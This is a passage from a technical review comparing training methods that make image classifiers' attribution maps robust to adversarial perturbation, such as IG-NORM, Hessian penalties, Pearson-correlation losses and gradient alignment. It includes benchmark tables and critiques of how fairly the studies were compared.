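| Flower | Ordinary adversarial | 55.87% | 0.7784 | 83.82% | 41.91% |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 64.68% | 0.7591 | 85.29% | 24.26% |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 66.33% | 0.7974 | 82.35% | 47.06% |

IG-SUM-NORM beat ordinary adversarial training on both attribution measures on every dataset, but the norm's contribution varied widely. On Flower, ordinary adversarial training raised the top-k intersection from 8.12% to 55.87%, and IG-SUM-NORM added about 10 points. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training gained only 7 points over natural training, and IG-SUM-NORM added another 26.

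IG-NORM had a lower Kendall's correlation than ordinary adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.6171 against 0.6251) and Flower (0.7591 against 0.7784). Its top-k intersection was higher on both datasets, so more of the most important pixels stayed in the top k, although the ranking as a whole was slightly less stable. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate IG-NORM's results when they describe their models as consistently better than adversarially trained ones in attribution robustness.

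The results also depend on the explanation method. When Chen and colleagues attacked and scored input gradients instead of IG maps, IG-SUM-NORM still had a higher top-k intersection than ordinary adversarial training on MNIST (61.67% against 47.95%), GTSRB and Flower. But it did worse on Fashion-MNIST (54.91% against 58.37%), the dataset where it had gained most with IG. Chen and colleagues do not explain the reversal and call for more investigation.

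Compared with adversarial training, the norm penalties reduced ordinary accuracy by at most about 2 points. IG-SUM-NORM's adversarial accuracy was somewhat lower on three datasets but higher on Flower, at 47.06% against 41.91% for adversarial training. The Flower test set has only 136 images, so this is a difference of 7 images, 64 against 57.

### A penalty that stayed large

When IG-NORM training stopped on MNIST, the classification loss was typically around 1, but the penalty term ‖IG(x, x̃)‖₁ was still far from zero, at between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the architecture may be unsuited to robust attributions, in addition to the problem of unstable second derivatives. Their scores therefore reflect an optimisation that only partly succeeded. A better optimiser might achieve more with the same objective, or it might reduce the penalty without improving the maps that people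 see.

The large remaining penalty also weakens the link to robust predictions, since only a small norm limits how far the loss can rise.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

IG-NORM attributes the loss for the correct label. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue that a norm penalty should cover the maps of two classes: the correct class y and the class y′ that an attacker wants the model to predict. With I(x, c) as the map for class c, their measure is

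D(x, x̃) = ½ ( ‖I(x, y) − I(x̃, y)‖₁ + ‖I(x, y′) − I(x̃, y′)‖₁ ).

Suppose that the scores in each map sum to the logit of its class, and that x̃ changes the prediction from y to y′. Then

D(x, x̃) ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_y′(x)).

This follows from completeness. Each norm is at least as large as the change in the corresponding logit, so together they are at least

[f_y(x) − f_y(x̃)] + [f_y′(x̃) − f_y′(x)].

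This can be rearranged into the lead of y over y′ on the original image plus the lead of y′ over y on the perturbed image. The second lead cannot be negative because the model now predicts y′. If D stays below half the original lead throughout the ball, no perturbation in the ball can make the model predict y′. A measure that covers only the correct class does not guarantee this, because an attacker can raise the logit of y′ without changing the correct class's logit or map.

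To test this, Boopathy and colleagues looked for perturbations that change the prediction but leave the maps as similar as possible. In one example, the attack made the model label an image of a monkey as a fish. A larger ε let the attacker reduce most versions of the measure for this image, but the two-class ℓ1 version stayed high and barely changed.

A defender does not know y′ in advance, so during training Boopathy and colleagues replace the second norm with an average over all wrong classes, weighted by the probability the model gives each class on x̃. They add the result to the ordinary loss on the original image. Their method Int searches for the x̃ that changes the maps most, while Int2 takes x̃ from a PGD attack on the prediction. Neither method includes the adversarial loss.

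They also switch from IG to class activation maps (CAM), which score regions of the image by a weighted sum of the activations in the last convolutional layer. Because a CAM contains activations rather than gradients with respect to the input, the search needs only first derivatives, which avoids the difficulty with ReLU. The IG-based methods took at least four times as long per training epoch as Int.

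On MNIST, Boopathy and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 and then attacked both predictions and CAMs with perturbations of that size and larger. The results cover 200 random test images.

| Training | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Adversarial accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Kendall's correlation of CAMs, ε = 0.3 | Kendall's correlation of CAMs, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.085 | −0.085 |
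| Ordinary adversarial | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.857 | 0.136 |
| IG-NORM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.278 | 0.094 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 88.0% | 0.0% | 0.850 | 0.389 |
| Int, correct class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 0.692 | 0.278 |
| Int | 79.0% | 14.0% | 0.913 | 0.320 |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 38.5% | 0.918 | 0.351 |

Adding the wrong classes to the penalty raised adversarial accuracy from 12.5% to 79.0%, which is good support for the two-class argument. Int and Int2 also had the most stable maps at the ε used in training. At ε = 0.4, IG-SUM-NORM had more stable maps than either, but Int2 with the adversarial loss added did better still, at 0.503.

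The comparison of maps favours Int and Int2 because it scored CAMs, and only these two methods used CAMs in training. IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM used pixel-level IG, and a penalty on one kind of map does not necessarily protect the other. On Restricted ImageNet at ε = 8/255, Int scored 0.946 and Int2 scored 0.952, compared with 0.884 for ordinary adversarial training. Boopathy and colleagues left the IG methods out of that experiment because computing IG on the larger network required too much computation.

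The adversarial accuracy of IG-NORM is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. At the same ε of 0.3, Chen and colleagues measured 81.43% and Boopathy and colleagues 0.5%. The two studies used different networks, and the PGD attack ran for 100 steps in the first and 200 in the second. Whatever caused the gap, IG-NORM's protection of predictions seems to depend heavily on the set-up. The explicit adversarial loss in IG-SUM-NORM, which scored about 88% in both studies, removes that dependence.

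### Penalising curvature instead

For a small perturbation δ, the quantity inside the IG-NORM penalty is approximately

IG(x, x + δ) ≈ δ ⊙ (∇L(x) + ½Hδ),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and H is the input Hessian of the loss. The main term contains the gradient itself, and its change appears only in the correction ½Hδ. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking its gradients, without making them any steadier in direction. Curvature penalties act on H directly. They also need no inner maximisation, since they describe the model at the training image and not at a perturbed one.

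*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* starts from a bound on the input gradient. If the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, then to first order

max ‖∇f(x̃) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ ε max |ξᵢ|,

where the ξᵢ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian. The proposed method, smooth surface regularisation (SSR), adds the largest eigenvalue to the loss:

L(x) + c max ξᵢ, with c a weight.

To make this work for ReLU networks, SSR takes the Hessian of the classification loss, which has the form Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J introduced earlier.

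With two classes the largest eigenvalue of this matrix has a simple form. If g₁ and g₂ are the input gradients of the two logits and p is now the probability of one class, the eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) ‖g₁ − g₂‖₂².

In this case SSR penalises the size of a gradient difference, weighted by how uncertain the model is, so it is similar to the older gradient penalties. In the experiments the weight c was 300,000 because the eigenvalue was very small compared with the loss.

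One experiment compared SSR with other training methods on 500 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-20, using a top-k attack and a targeted attack at four values of ε from 2 to 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. SSR gave more robust attributions than natural training on nearly every measure, for input gradients, IG and averaged gradients. It was about as good as ordinary adversarial training and sometimes better. IG-NORM performed best, but it took longer to train and lost more accuracy.

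This ranking is uncertain for two reasons. IG-NORM was sensitive to the starting weights, so the reported figures come from its best attempt. Ordinary adversarial training used perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.25, whereas the test limited the change to each pixel. If pixels range from 0 to 1, shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.43. Even the weakest attack could therefore use larger perturbations than any in adversarial training, so a model trained on matching perturbations might have done better.

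Where SSR penalises only the direction of greatest curvature, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, penalise curvature in all directions. Their measure is the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries of H, where H is now the Hessian of the winning class's output. The change in the input gradient along any curve from x to x̃ is at most the length of the curve times the largest value of ‖H‖_F. To keep this value small, they train with

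L(x) + ζ‖H(x)‖_F², with ζ a weight.

Computing H exactly takes one backward pass for every input value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by estimating ‖H‖_F² with a random vector v whose entries are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of ‖Hv‖₂² is ‖H‖_F². Computing Hv takes only two backward passes, one for the gradient ∇f and one for the derivative of the scalar vᵀ∇f. Averaging over a batch of images and vectors reduces the noise in the estimate.

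They add two cheaper ways to reduce curvature. For a fully connected network with L layers (L here is a number, not the loss), weight matrices W⁽ˡ⁾ and an activation function whose first and second derivatives are at most Σ₁ and Σ₂ in absolute value, they prove that

‖H‖_F ≤ Σₘ ( Πₗ≤ₘ ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖_F² × Πₗ>ₘ ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖_F ) Σ₁^(L+m−2) Σ₂, with m from 1 to L.

Smaller weights lower this bound, which is a reason to train with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. A smoother activation function also lowers it. For softplus, Σ₂ is β/4, so a smaller β gives a smaller bound. Here the finished network uses softplus, whereas the attribution attacks and some of the defences use it only as a temporary replacement for ReLU.

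Dombrowski and colleagues tested the methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with several kinds of explanation, including input gradients and IG. Each method increased the Pearson correlation between the explanations of the original and perturbed images, and a network that combined all three did best. However, they perturbed the images with random Gaussian noise and did not search for the worst case. Ghorbani and colleagues had found that deliberate attacks do far more damage than random noise, so these results show that explanations became more stable under typical small changes, but largely do not test whether they resist an attacker.

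Later work has used these methods mainly as baselines. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares its method with weight decay, softplus, and the exact and estimated Hessian penalties, and describes the exact penalty as very time-consuming. Its own method targets the ranking of the features instead of the size of the change in the attributions.

### Weighting the change and sharpening the map

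The plain ℓ1 norm gives a change of 0.1 the same cost in any pixel. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* argues that changes to important pixels should cost more, and that an important pixel may safely become even more important. Let A be the IG map of the correct class's probability on the original image, computed from a black image, and ΔA the change in that map under the perturbation. The weighted penalty is

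Σ |ΔAᵢ| over pixels where ΔAᵢ and Aᵢ have opposite signs, plus
Σ |Aᵢ ΔAᵢ| over pixels where they have the same sign.

The penalty equals the full change when a score moves towards zero, and the change times the score's original size when it grows. The paper equates ΔA with the IG along the path from x to x̃, which is correct only for models without interactions between pixels.

Because of the weights, a perturbation can reverse the order of two pixels and incur little penalty. Suppose one pixel has a score of 0.30 and another a score of 0.01. Raising the second score to 0.40 reverses their order but adds only 0.01 × 0.39, or about 0.004, to the penalty. Completeness limits the problem somewhat, because if the class probability stays the same, other scores must fall by a total of 0.39, and the penalty applies in full to any positive score that moves towards zero.

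A contrastive term accompanies the weighted one. Let T be the map of the correct class and N the map of the strongest wrong class, both on the perturbed image, with a softmax turning each into a probability distribution over pixels. If U is the uniform distribution, the term is

KL(U‖N) − KL(U‖T),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimising it flattens the map of the wrong class and concentrates the map of the correct class on few pixels. The reasoning is that an object usually fills only part of a picture. A concentrated map may also have larger gaps between its scores, so that a given change is less likely to reorder them.

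Training minimises the classification loss on the perturbed image plus both terms, each with a weight of 1. The search for that image maximises the classification loss plus the ℓ1 norm of its IG, much as in IG-SUM-NORM. Training took at most 20 to 25% longer than with IG-SUM-NORM. The top-k intersection was higher on all of the same four datasets and network designs.

| Dataset | Ordinary adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM | Contrastive term only | Weighted term only | Both terms |
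|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.56% | 72.45% | 76.62% | 77.88% | 81.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.12% | 72.08% | 78.77% | 79.11% | 81.50% |
| GTSRB | 68.85% | 74.04% | not reported | not reported | 77.15% |
| Flower | 55.87% | 66.33% | 67.95% | 68.41% | 69.50% |

Kendall's correlation also rose on every dataset, for example from 0.6747 to 0.7216 on Fashion-MNIST, and adversarial accuracy was higher than with IG-SUM-NORM.

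The margins are less certain than they look. The scores for ordinary adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM exactly match those of Chen and colleagues, but *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* describes its figures as medians, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs as averages. If both descriptions are correct, the table compares the median of one method with the mean of another. The new models also trained for longer on two datasets, with 90,000 steps instead of 70,000 on Flower and 100,000 instead of 70,000 on GTSRB.

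It is also unclear which part of the method produces the gain. Removing the weights, so that the penalty also counts score increases in full, lowered the top-k intersection only from 81.00% to 79.00% on MNIST and from 69.50% to 68.71% on Flower. The contrastive term alone worked almost as well as the weighted term alone, although it never compares the original map with the perturbed one. A direct penalty on the change in the map therefore seems to account for only part of the improvement over IG-SUM-NORM.

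The contrastive term's effect is surprising because the term seems so small. The correct class's scores add up to a difference between two probabilities, so their sum is at most 1. Even if one pixel of a 784-pixel MNIST image had a score of 1 and all the others had 0, KL(U‖T) would be only about 0.0009. The term can matter next to the classification loss only if individual scores are much larger and mostly cancel, or if the training code scales them differently from the published formula.

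Another experiment used a much larger network, WRN-28-10, to match the tests of Singh and colleagues. On Flower, the top-k intersection reached 95.50%, compared with 79.84% for ART and 80.84% for ordinary adversarial training. On GTSRB it was 92.14%, barely above ART's 91.96%. Ordinary adversarial training scored 25 points higher on Flower in this set-up than with the small ResNet. That difference is more than twice IG-SUM-NORM's gain over ordinary adversarial training on the small network, so comparing scores of methods tested on different architectures is unreliable.

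## What changes when Pearson correlation is the objective?

A norm penalty grows with any change in the scores, even a uniform doubling that leaves the ranking of the pixels intact. Ivankay and colleagues wanted an objective closer to the ranking. They built their loss on ρ, the Pearson correlation between the attributions of the original and perturbed images:

PCL = 1 − (ρ + 1)/2.

The loss is 0 for perfectly correlated maps, 1/2 for uncorrelated maps and 1 for opposite ones. AAT, short for adversarial attributional training, adds it to the classification loss on the original image:

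L(x) + λ max PCL(IG(x̃), IG(x)).

AdvAAT searches for a single image that damages the prediction and the attribution together:

max [ L(x̃) + λ PCL(IG(x̃), IG(x)) ].

Both objectives take the maximum over images x̃ within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x. Their IG maps use a black image as the baseline, so unlike IG-NORM, the objectives compare the maps a user would see.

### Why correlation can stand in for a ranking

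Ivankay and colleagues call Pearson correlation a good proxy for top-k intersection and Kendall's rank correlation, but they do not prove it. One argument for the claim is that multiplying all the attribution values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, changes neither the Pearson correlation nor the ranking. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, note that Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

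Pearson correlation still depends on the sizes of the scores, so a few large ones can dominate it. For example, the maps (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) have a Pearson correlation of 0.999, so the loss is almost zero, even though the three small scores have reversed their order and Kendall's correlation is 0. Training with a Pearson objective should therefore protect the most important pixels better than the full ranking.

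### Results on five datasets

Ivankay and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Restricted ImageNet. For AAT and AdvAAT, they fine-tuned the naturally trained model. They then attacked the IG maps with the top-k version of IFIA, using seven steps and three restarts. They set k to 50 for the two MNIST datasets, 100 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 300 for Restricted ImageNet.

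Each cell below gives the top-k intersection followed by Kendall's correlation, averaged over three runs. A dagger marks numbers that Ivankay and colleagues copied from the rival method's paper.

| Dataset | Natural | Ordinary adversarial | ART | IG-SUM-NORM | AAT | AdvAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.43 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.19 | 0.52 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.31† | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
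| Fashion-MNIST | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.67† | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 / −0.02 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.92† | not reported | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.71 |
| GTSRB | 0.39 / 0.19 | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.92 / 0.89† | 0.74 / 0.77† | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.08 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.86 | not reported | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.79 |

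The correlation objectives had the best scores on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. ART did poorly there, and Ivankay and colleagues blame the black pixels, which give it no training signal. When they changed the pixel range to −1 to 1, so that black was no longer zero, ART barely improved on MNIST (0.58 and 0.43), and its Kendall's correlation on Fashion-MNIST fell to 0.45.

On the other three datasets, they describe their methods as comparable to the best rival in top-k intersection and slightly worse in Kendall's correlation. That is fair for Restricted ImageNet but generous for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, Kendall's correlation was 0.71 for AdvAAT and 0.92 for ART, and on GTSRB, AdvAAT was also 8 points behind in top-k intersection. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, the gap was wider in Kendall's correlation than in top-k intersection, as one would expect when large scores dominate the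 objective.

The objectives also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. AAT classified 73.7% of unperturbed test images correctly and AdvAAT 72.2%, compared with 89.9% for natural training and 80.3% for ordinary adversarial training. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT lost less than a percentage point.

The copied figures make several of these comparisons unreliable. For IG-SUM-NORM, Chen and colleagues used k = 100 on the MNIST datasets, and their attack ran for 200 steps, according to Wang and Kong. Chen and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues each ran ordinary adversarial training themselves, which gives an idea of how much the set-up matters. On Fashion-MNIST, it scored 46% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 71% in Ivankay and colleagues' tests. IG-SUM-NORM beat the 46% by 26 points, and AdvAAT beat the 71% by only 10, so AdvAAT's lead over IG-SUM-NORM on this dataset may come from the easier test.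 On MNIST, AdvAAT had the larger gain over ordinary adversarial training, 25 points compared with 10 for IG-SUM-NORM.

Ivankay and colleagues trained ART themselves on only one of the three harder datasets, Restricted ImageNet. ART was slightly ahead of AdvAAT there on both attribution scores, on accuracy (82.3% against 80.2%) and on adversarial accuracy (67.7% against 61.1%).

An attack of seven steps is also short. When Wang and Kong retrained AdvAAT on MNIST and attacked it with 200 steps, 51.74% of the top pixels stayed in place instead of 77%. They used a different network and k = 100, so the longer attack may explain only part of the drop.

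### The effect of the starting weights

Ivankay and colleagues trained their MNIST network from seven weight initialisations, including PyTorch's default and several standard random schemes. This time they attacked and scored the absolute values of the input gradients. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the seven initialisations.

| Training | Accuracy | Top-k intersection | Kendall's rank correlation |
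|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98.8–99.2% | 0.09–0.27 | 0.03–0.20 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 98.8–99.1% | 0.11–0.40 | 0.01–0.55 |
| AAT | 98.3–98.9% | 0.30–0.39 | 0.18–0.28 |

Accuracy hardly varied across initialisation schemes, but the top-k intersection of the adversarially trained model varied almost fourfold. AAT's varied much less and was usually higher, though some schemes reversed the comparison. Ordinary adversarial training had a higher top-k intersection than AAT with one uniform scheme (0.40 against 0.33) and a higher Kendall's correlation with Glorot normal (0.55 against 0.28). A defence tested with a single initialisation could therefore look better or worse than a rival by luck. Ivankay and colleagues give one result per scheme, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the scheme and how much from differences between runs.

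In this test, AAT's top-k intersection averaged about half its value with IG maps, and its Kendall's correlation averaged about a third of its value with IG maps. AAT's objective protects IG, and that protection may carry over only partly to the input gradient.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) concluded, by contrast, that initialisation has little influence on a trained model's input gradients. It tested whether the gradients highlighted the digit in images that contained one block with a digit and one with an uninformative patch. Both findings can be true, because gradients can fail to pick out the digit whatever the starting weights, while how much an attack damages the gradients still depends on those weights.

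### Softplus in the attack and in the model

Measured robustness also depends on the softplus parameter β, as the failure of IFIA at extreme values showed. In the attack of Ivankay and colleagues, changing β affects only how well the search works, not the model or its maps. Apart from the copied figures, the scores in the five-dataset comparison come from attacks with β = 1. Attacks with another value might have found more damaging perturbations for some models, so a safer test would try several values on each model and report the lowest score.

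When softplus is part of the model itself, β changes the real robustness. Dombrowski and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a softplus network with output g and unit-length gradient n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ βC × d(p, q),

where p and q are inputs with the same output, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between them along which the output stays constant, and C depends on the weights. A smaller β therefore limits how far the explanation can turn. They used this for a defence without retraining, which computes the explanation on a copy of the ReLU network with softplus and β around 1. This largely restored the original maps of manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation directly, but in their tests it was still much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed one.

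*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* found that ResNet-50 is highly sensitive to the choice of activation function on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Swapping the activation after training made attributions much more robust but could reduce accuracy significantly.

### How Pearson correlation relates to cosine similarity

Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean before it compares directions, so its difference from cosine similarity depends on the size of those means. Let the two maps a and b have d features each, means μ and μ′, and standard deviations σ and σ′. The average product of corresponding scores is the covariance plus the product of the means:

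(1/d) Σ aᵢbᵢ = ρσσ′ + μμ′.

The average squared score of a is σ² + μ², and likewise for b. Dividing the first quantity by the square roots of the other two gives

cos = (ρσσ′ + μμ′) / √((σ² + μ²)(σ′² + μ′²)).

In *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009) derived an equivalent formula, written in terms of norms, for vectors of citation counts. They excluded constant vectors, for which the Pearson correlation is undefined (0/0).

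If both means are zero, the formula reduces to cos = ρ. If they are small compared with the standard deviations, the two measures nearly agree. Suppose both maps have the same ratio r = μ/σ. Then

1 − cos = (1 − ρ)/(1 + r²).

At r = 0.1, 1 − cos and 1 − ρ differ by 1%. At r = 1, 1 − cos equals (1 − ρ)/2, which is the AAT loss. An attack can change the ratio r for only one of the two maps, in which case the full formula applies.

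Adding zeros to both maps brings their Pearson correlation closer to their cosine similarity. Egghe and Leydesdorff recount that critics of Pearson correlation in citation research object that adding zeros to both vectors changes the correlation but not the cosine. In the earlier example of (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), the Pearson correlation was 0.50 and the cosine similarity was 0.93. With three zeros appended to each map, the correlation rises to 0.88, and with 97 zeros it reaches 0.93. A large background of pixels with zero scores in both maps has the same effect.

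Pearson correlation and cosine similarity differ more when the maps contain absolute values, because positive and negative scores no longer cancel in the mean. If the signed scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the mean of their absolute values is about 1.3 times the standard deviation of those values. Two unrelated maps of such values have a Pearson correlation of about 0 but a cosine similarity of about 0.64. Some studies do discard the signs. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, summed absolute values over the colour channels before comparing maps.

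### What completeness fixes

For signed IG, completeness gives the mean directly:

μ = [F(x) − F(x′)]/d.

On an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a logit 10 above its value for the reference input gives a mean score of 0.013 per pixel. Pearson correlation subtracts this mean, which removes the model's output from the map. This also shows why a high Pearson correlation does not protect the prediction.

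Completeness does not fix the standard deviation, so the ratio r depends on how the scores are spread. If 100 pixels score 0.1 each and the rest score 0, r is 0.38 and 1 − cos is 13% smaller than 1 − ρ. If 60 pixels score +0.5, 40 score −0.5 and the rest score 0, the sum is still 10, but r falls to 0.07 and 1 − cos is only 0.5% smaller than 1 − ρ. Taking absolute values of these scores raises r to 0.38 again. The choice between Pearson correlation and cosine similarity as the training objective therefore matters less when the signed scores cancel more.

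### Are nearly constant maps a problem?

Wang and Kong object that Pearson correlation is unstable for attributions with a small variance. Slightly perturbing such a map can produce any correlation with the original from −1 to 1. For example, if the original map is (1.001, 1, 0.999), the perturbed map (1.011, 1, 0.989) has a correlation of 1 with it, and (0.991, 1, 1.009) has a correlation of −1, although no score changes by more than 0.01. The cosine similarity to the original is above 0.9999 in both cases.

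However, Kendall's correlation is also 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The ranking of nearly equal scores is unstable, and Pearson correlation shares that instability. Cosine similarity barely changes even when the order is completely reversed, although the usual robustness scores measure that order. One can still argue that a ranking of nearly equal scores means little and that training should ignore it.

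The objection also requires the variance to be small relative to the change in the map. The centred original map has length σ√d. If the centred change is at most t times as long, with t below 1, the angle between the two centred maps has a sine of at most t, so

ρ ≥ √(1 − t²).

If the attributions change by half their original spread, their correlation with the originals is still at least about 0.87. The correlation cannot become negative until the change exceeds the spread.

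The same bound holds for cosine similarity if we replace σ√d with the full length of the map, √(d(σ² + μ²)). Cosine similarity is therefore unstable when a map is close to zero, since a small change can then turn the map in any direction. The theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this case by assuming a minimum length for the gradient. For a signed map with a small mean, the two lengths are almost equal, so the two measures are almost equally stable.

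IG has some protection against both problems. By completeness, the length of an IG map is at least |F(x) − F(x′)|/√d, so it cannot vanish while the output differs from that of the reference input. A constant map has exactly this minimum length, so completeness does not rule it out, but black pixels do when the reference input is black, because they score zero. If a fraction q of the pixels is not black, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores satisfy |μ|/σ ≤ √(q/(1 − q)), so σ is at least |μ| when at least half the image is black. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) notes that most of the area of an MNIST image is black. The original IG maps on MNIST therefore cannot be nearly constant unless all their scores are close to zero.

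Input gradients have neither protection, and training can make them very small. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) found in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* that ordinary adversarial training reduced the gradient's ℓ1 norm to about 2% of its value under natural training, on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Shrinking the original and perturbed gradients by the same factor leaves the angle between them unchanged, so small gradients alone do not make cosine similarity unstable.

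Neither Wang and Kong nor Ivankay and colleagues report how often trained models produce nearly constant attributions. The nearest measurements come from sparsity research, which uses the Gini index. The index is 0 when all scores have the same size and approaches 1 when a few pixels dominate. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average index of IG maps by 0.06 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by 0.08 on CIFAR-10. Chen, Dong and Xie found that the index of input gradients rose from 0.53 to 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.54 to 0.93 on ImageNet-100.

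If a map's absolute scores have a Gini index of G, their standard deviation is at least √2 × G times their mean. At 0.53, the lowest of these averages, the standard deviation is at least 75% of the mean. Typical maps are therefore far from constant, and adversarial training makes them vary even more. A minority of maps could still be flat, because these figures are averages, and neither study tested models trained with AAT or AdvAAT. Wang and Kong's cosine regulariser outperformed the Pearson loss when they added each to TRADES, but they don't report the variances of the attributions, so it is unclear whether instability explains the result.

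## Why train on the angle between attributions?

A network can lower a norm penalty on attribution changes just by shrinking all its gradients. Suppose the input gradient is (1, 0) at the original image and (0, 1) at the perturbed one, an ℓ2 distance of 1.41. If the network divides all its logits by 100, the distance falls to 0.014, but the two gradients are still at right angles. The predicted class stays the same, and so do the maps a user sees, because software usually rescales a saliency map to a fixed brightness range before displaying it.

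*Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) states as a lemma that multiplying the parameters of a final fully connected layer by a positive number α also multiplies every logit, the distance between two gradients and the norm of a logit's input Hessian by α. In any network with such a layer, scaling down the layer's parameters can therefore make the gradient distance and the Hessian norm arbitrarily small without changing any prediction or the direction of any gradient.

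During training, smaller logits make predictions less confident, which raises the classification loss on images the model classifies correctly. The lemma shows that a low penalty can come from short gradients, but how often this happens has to be measured in experiments.

To illustrate the problem, Joo and colleagues trained four two-layer networks on a synthetic two-class dataset and compared each network's gradients at two nearby points close to the decision boundary. With ReLU, the gradients pointed in very different directions. Softplus brought them closer in both distance and angle. The third network combined softplus with a maximum-entropy regulariser, which rewards uncertain predictions. The distance between its gradients was small, but so was their cosine similarity, because the gradients had mostly become shorter without lining up. The fourth network used their proposed method, and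 its gradients were both close together and aligned. The third network shows that gradients can be a small distance apart and still differ widely in angle. However, the maximum-entropy term does not penalise attribution changes, so the example does not show that such penalties produce this result.

### Local gradient alignment

Joo and colleagues measure the change in direction with

C(x, δ) = ½ (1 − cos(∇f(x + δ), ∇f(x))),

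where f is the logit of the correct class. Rescaling the network does not affect C. It is the Pearson loss of Ivankay and colleagues without the subtraction of the means, applied to input gradients instead of IG. For a perturbation δ of small ℓ2 length ε, they prove that

C(x, δ) ≤ (ε‖H‖_F + O(ε²)) / ‖∇f(x + δ)‖₂,

where H is the input Hessian of f. Dividing all the logits by 100 shrinks the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the bound stays where it was. A curvature penalty tightens the bound only if it reduces the Hessian by a larger factor than the gradient.

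They do not recommend training on the angle alone, because it leaves the length of the gradient free. The gradient could keep its direction throughout the ball around x while shrinking towards zero at the edge, then flip to the opposite direction just outside. Their objective therefore includes both measures:

L(x) + E[ λ₁ C(x, δ) + λ₂ ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖₂ ].

The expectation E is over perturbations δ drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball, and training uses one draw per step. There is no inner maximisation, so this is not adversarial training. Joo and colleagues say they aim for "probable robustness" and do not consider the worst case. They also hold ∇f(x) constant when computing the weight update, which made training about 25% faster without significantly affecting accuracy or robustness.

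When the weight on the cosine term, λ₁, was large, some models produced maps that highlighted the edges in every image, whatever the image showed. These maps were extremely stable under noise, but they no longer identified the pixels that mattered to the prediction.

### How much the cosine term adds

The experiments used two measures besides accuracy. Noise similarity is the average cosine similarity between an image's attribution map and the maps of randomly perturbed copies. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as pixels are restored to a black image in order of their attribution scores. The attacked insertion score uses the order from the image's map after a targeted attack that tries to make the map look like a picture frame. The attack ran for 100 steps with ε = 2/255 on ResNet-18 and 4/255 on LeNet, a small convolutional network. All the networks used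 softplus with β = 3.

The table gives the results for input gradients. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | Noise similarity | Insertion | Attacked insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Natural | 86.8% | 0.760 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | ART | 86.3% | 0.837 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | Hessian penalty | 86.3% | 0.872 | 37.6 | 31.7 |
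| CIFAR-10, LeNet | ℓ2 only | 86.4% | 0.881 | 41.1 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | ℓ2 and cosine | 86.1% | 0.895 | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Natural | 94.0% | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Hessian penalty | 93.3% | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
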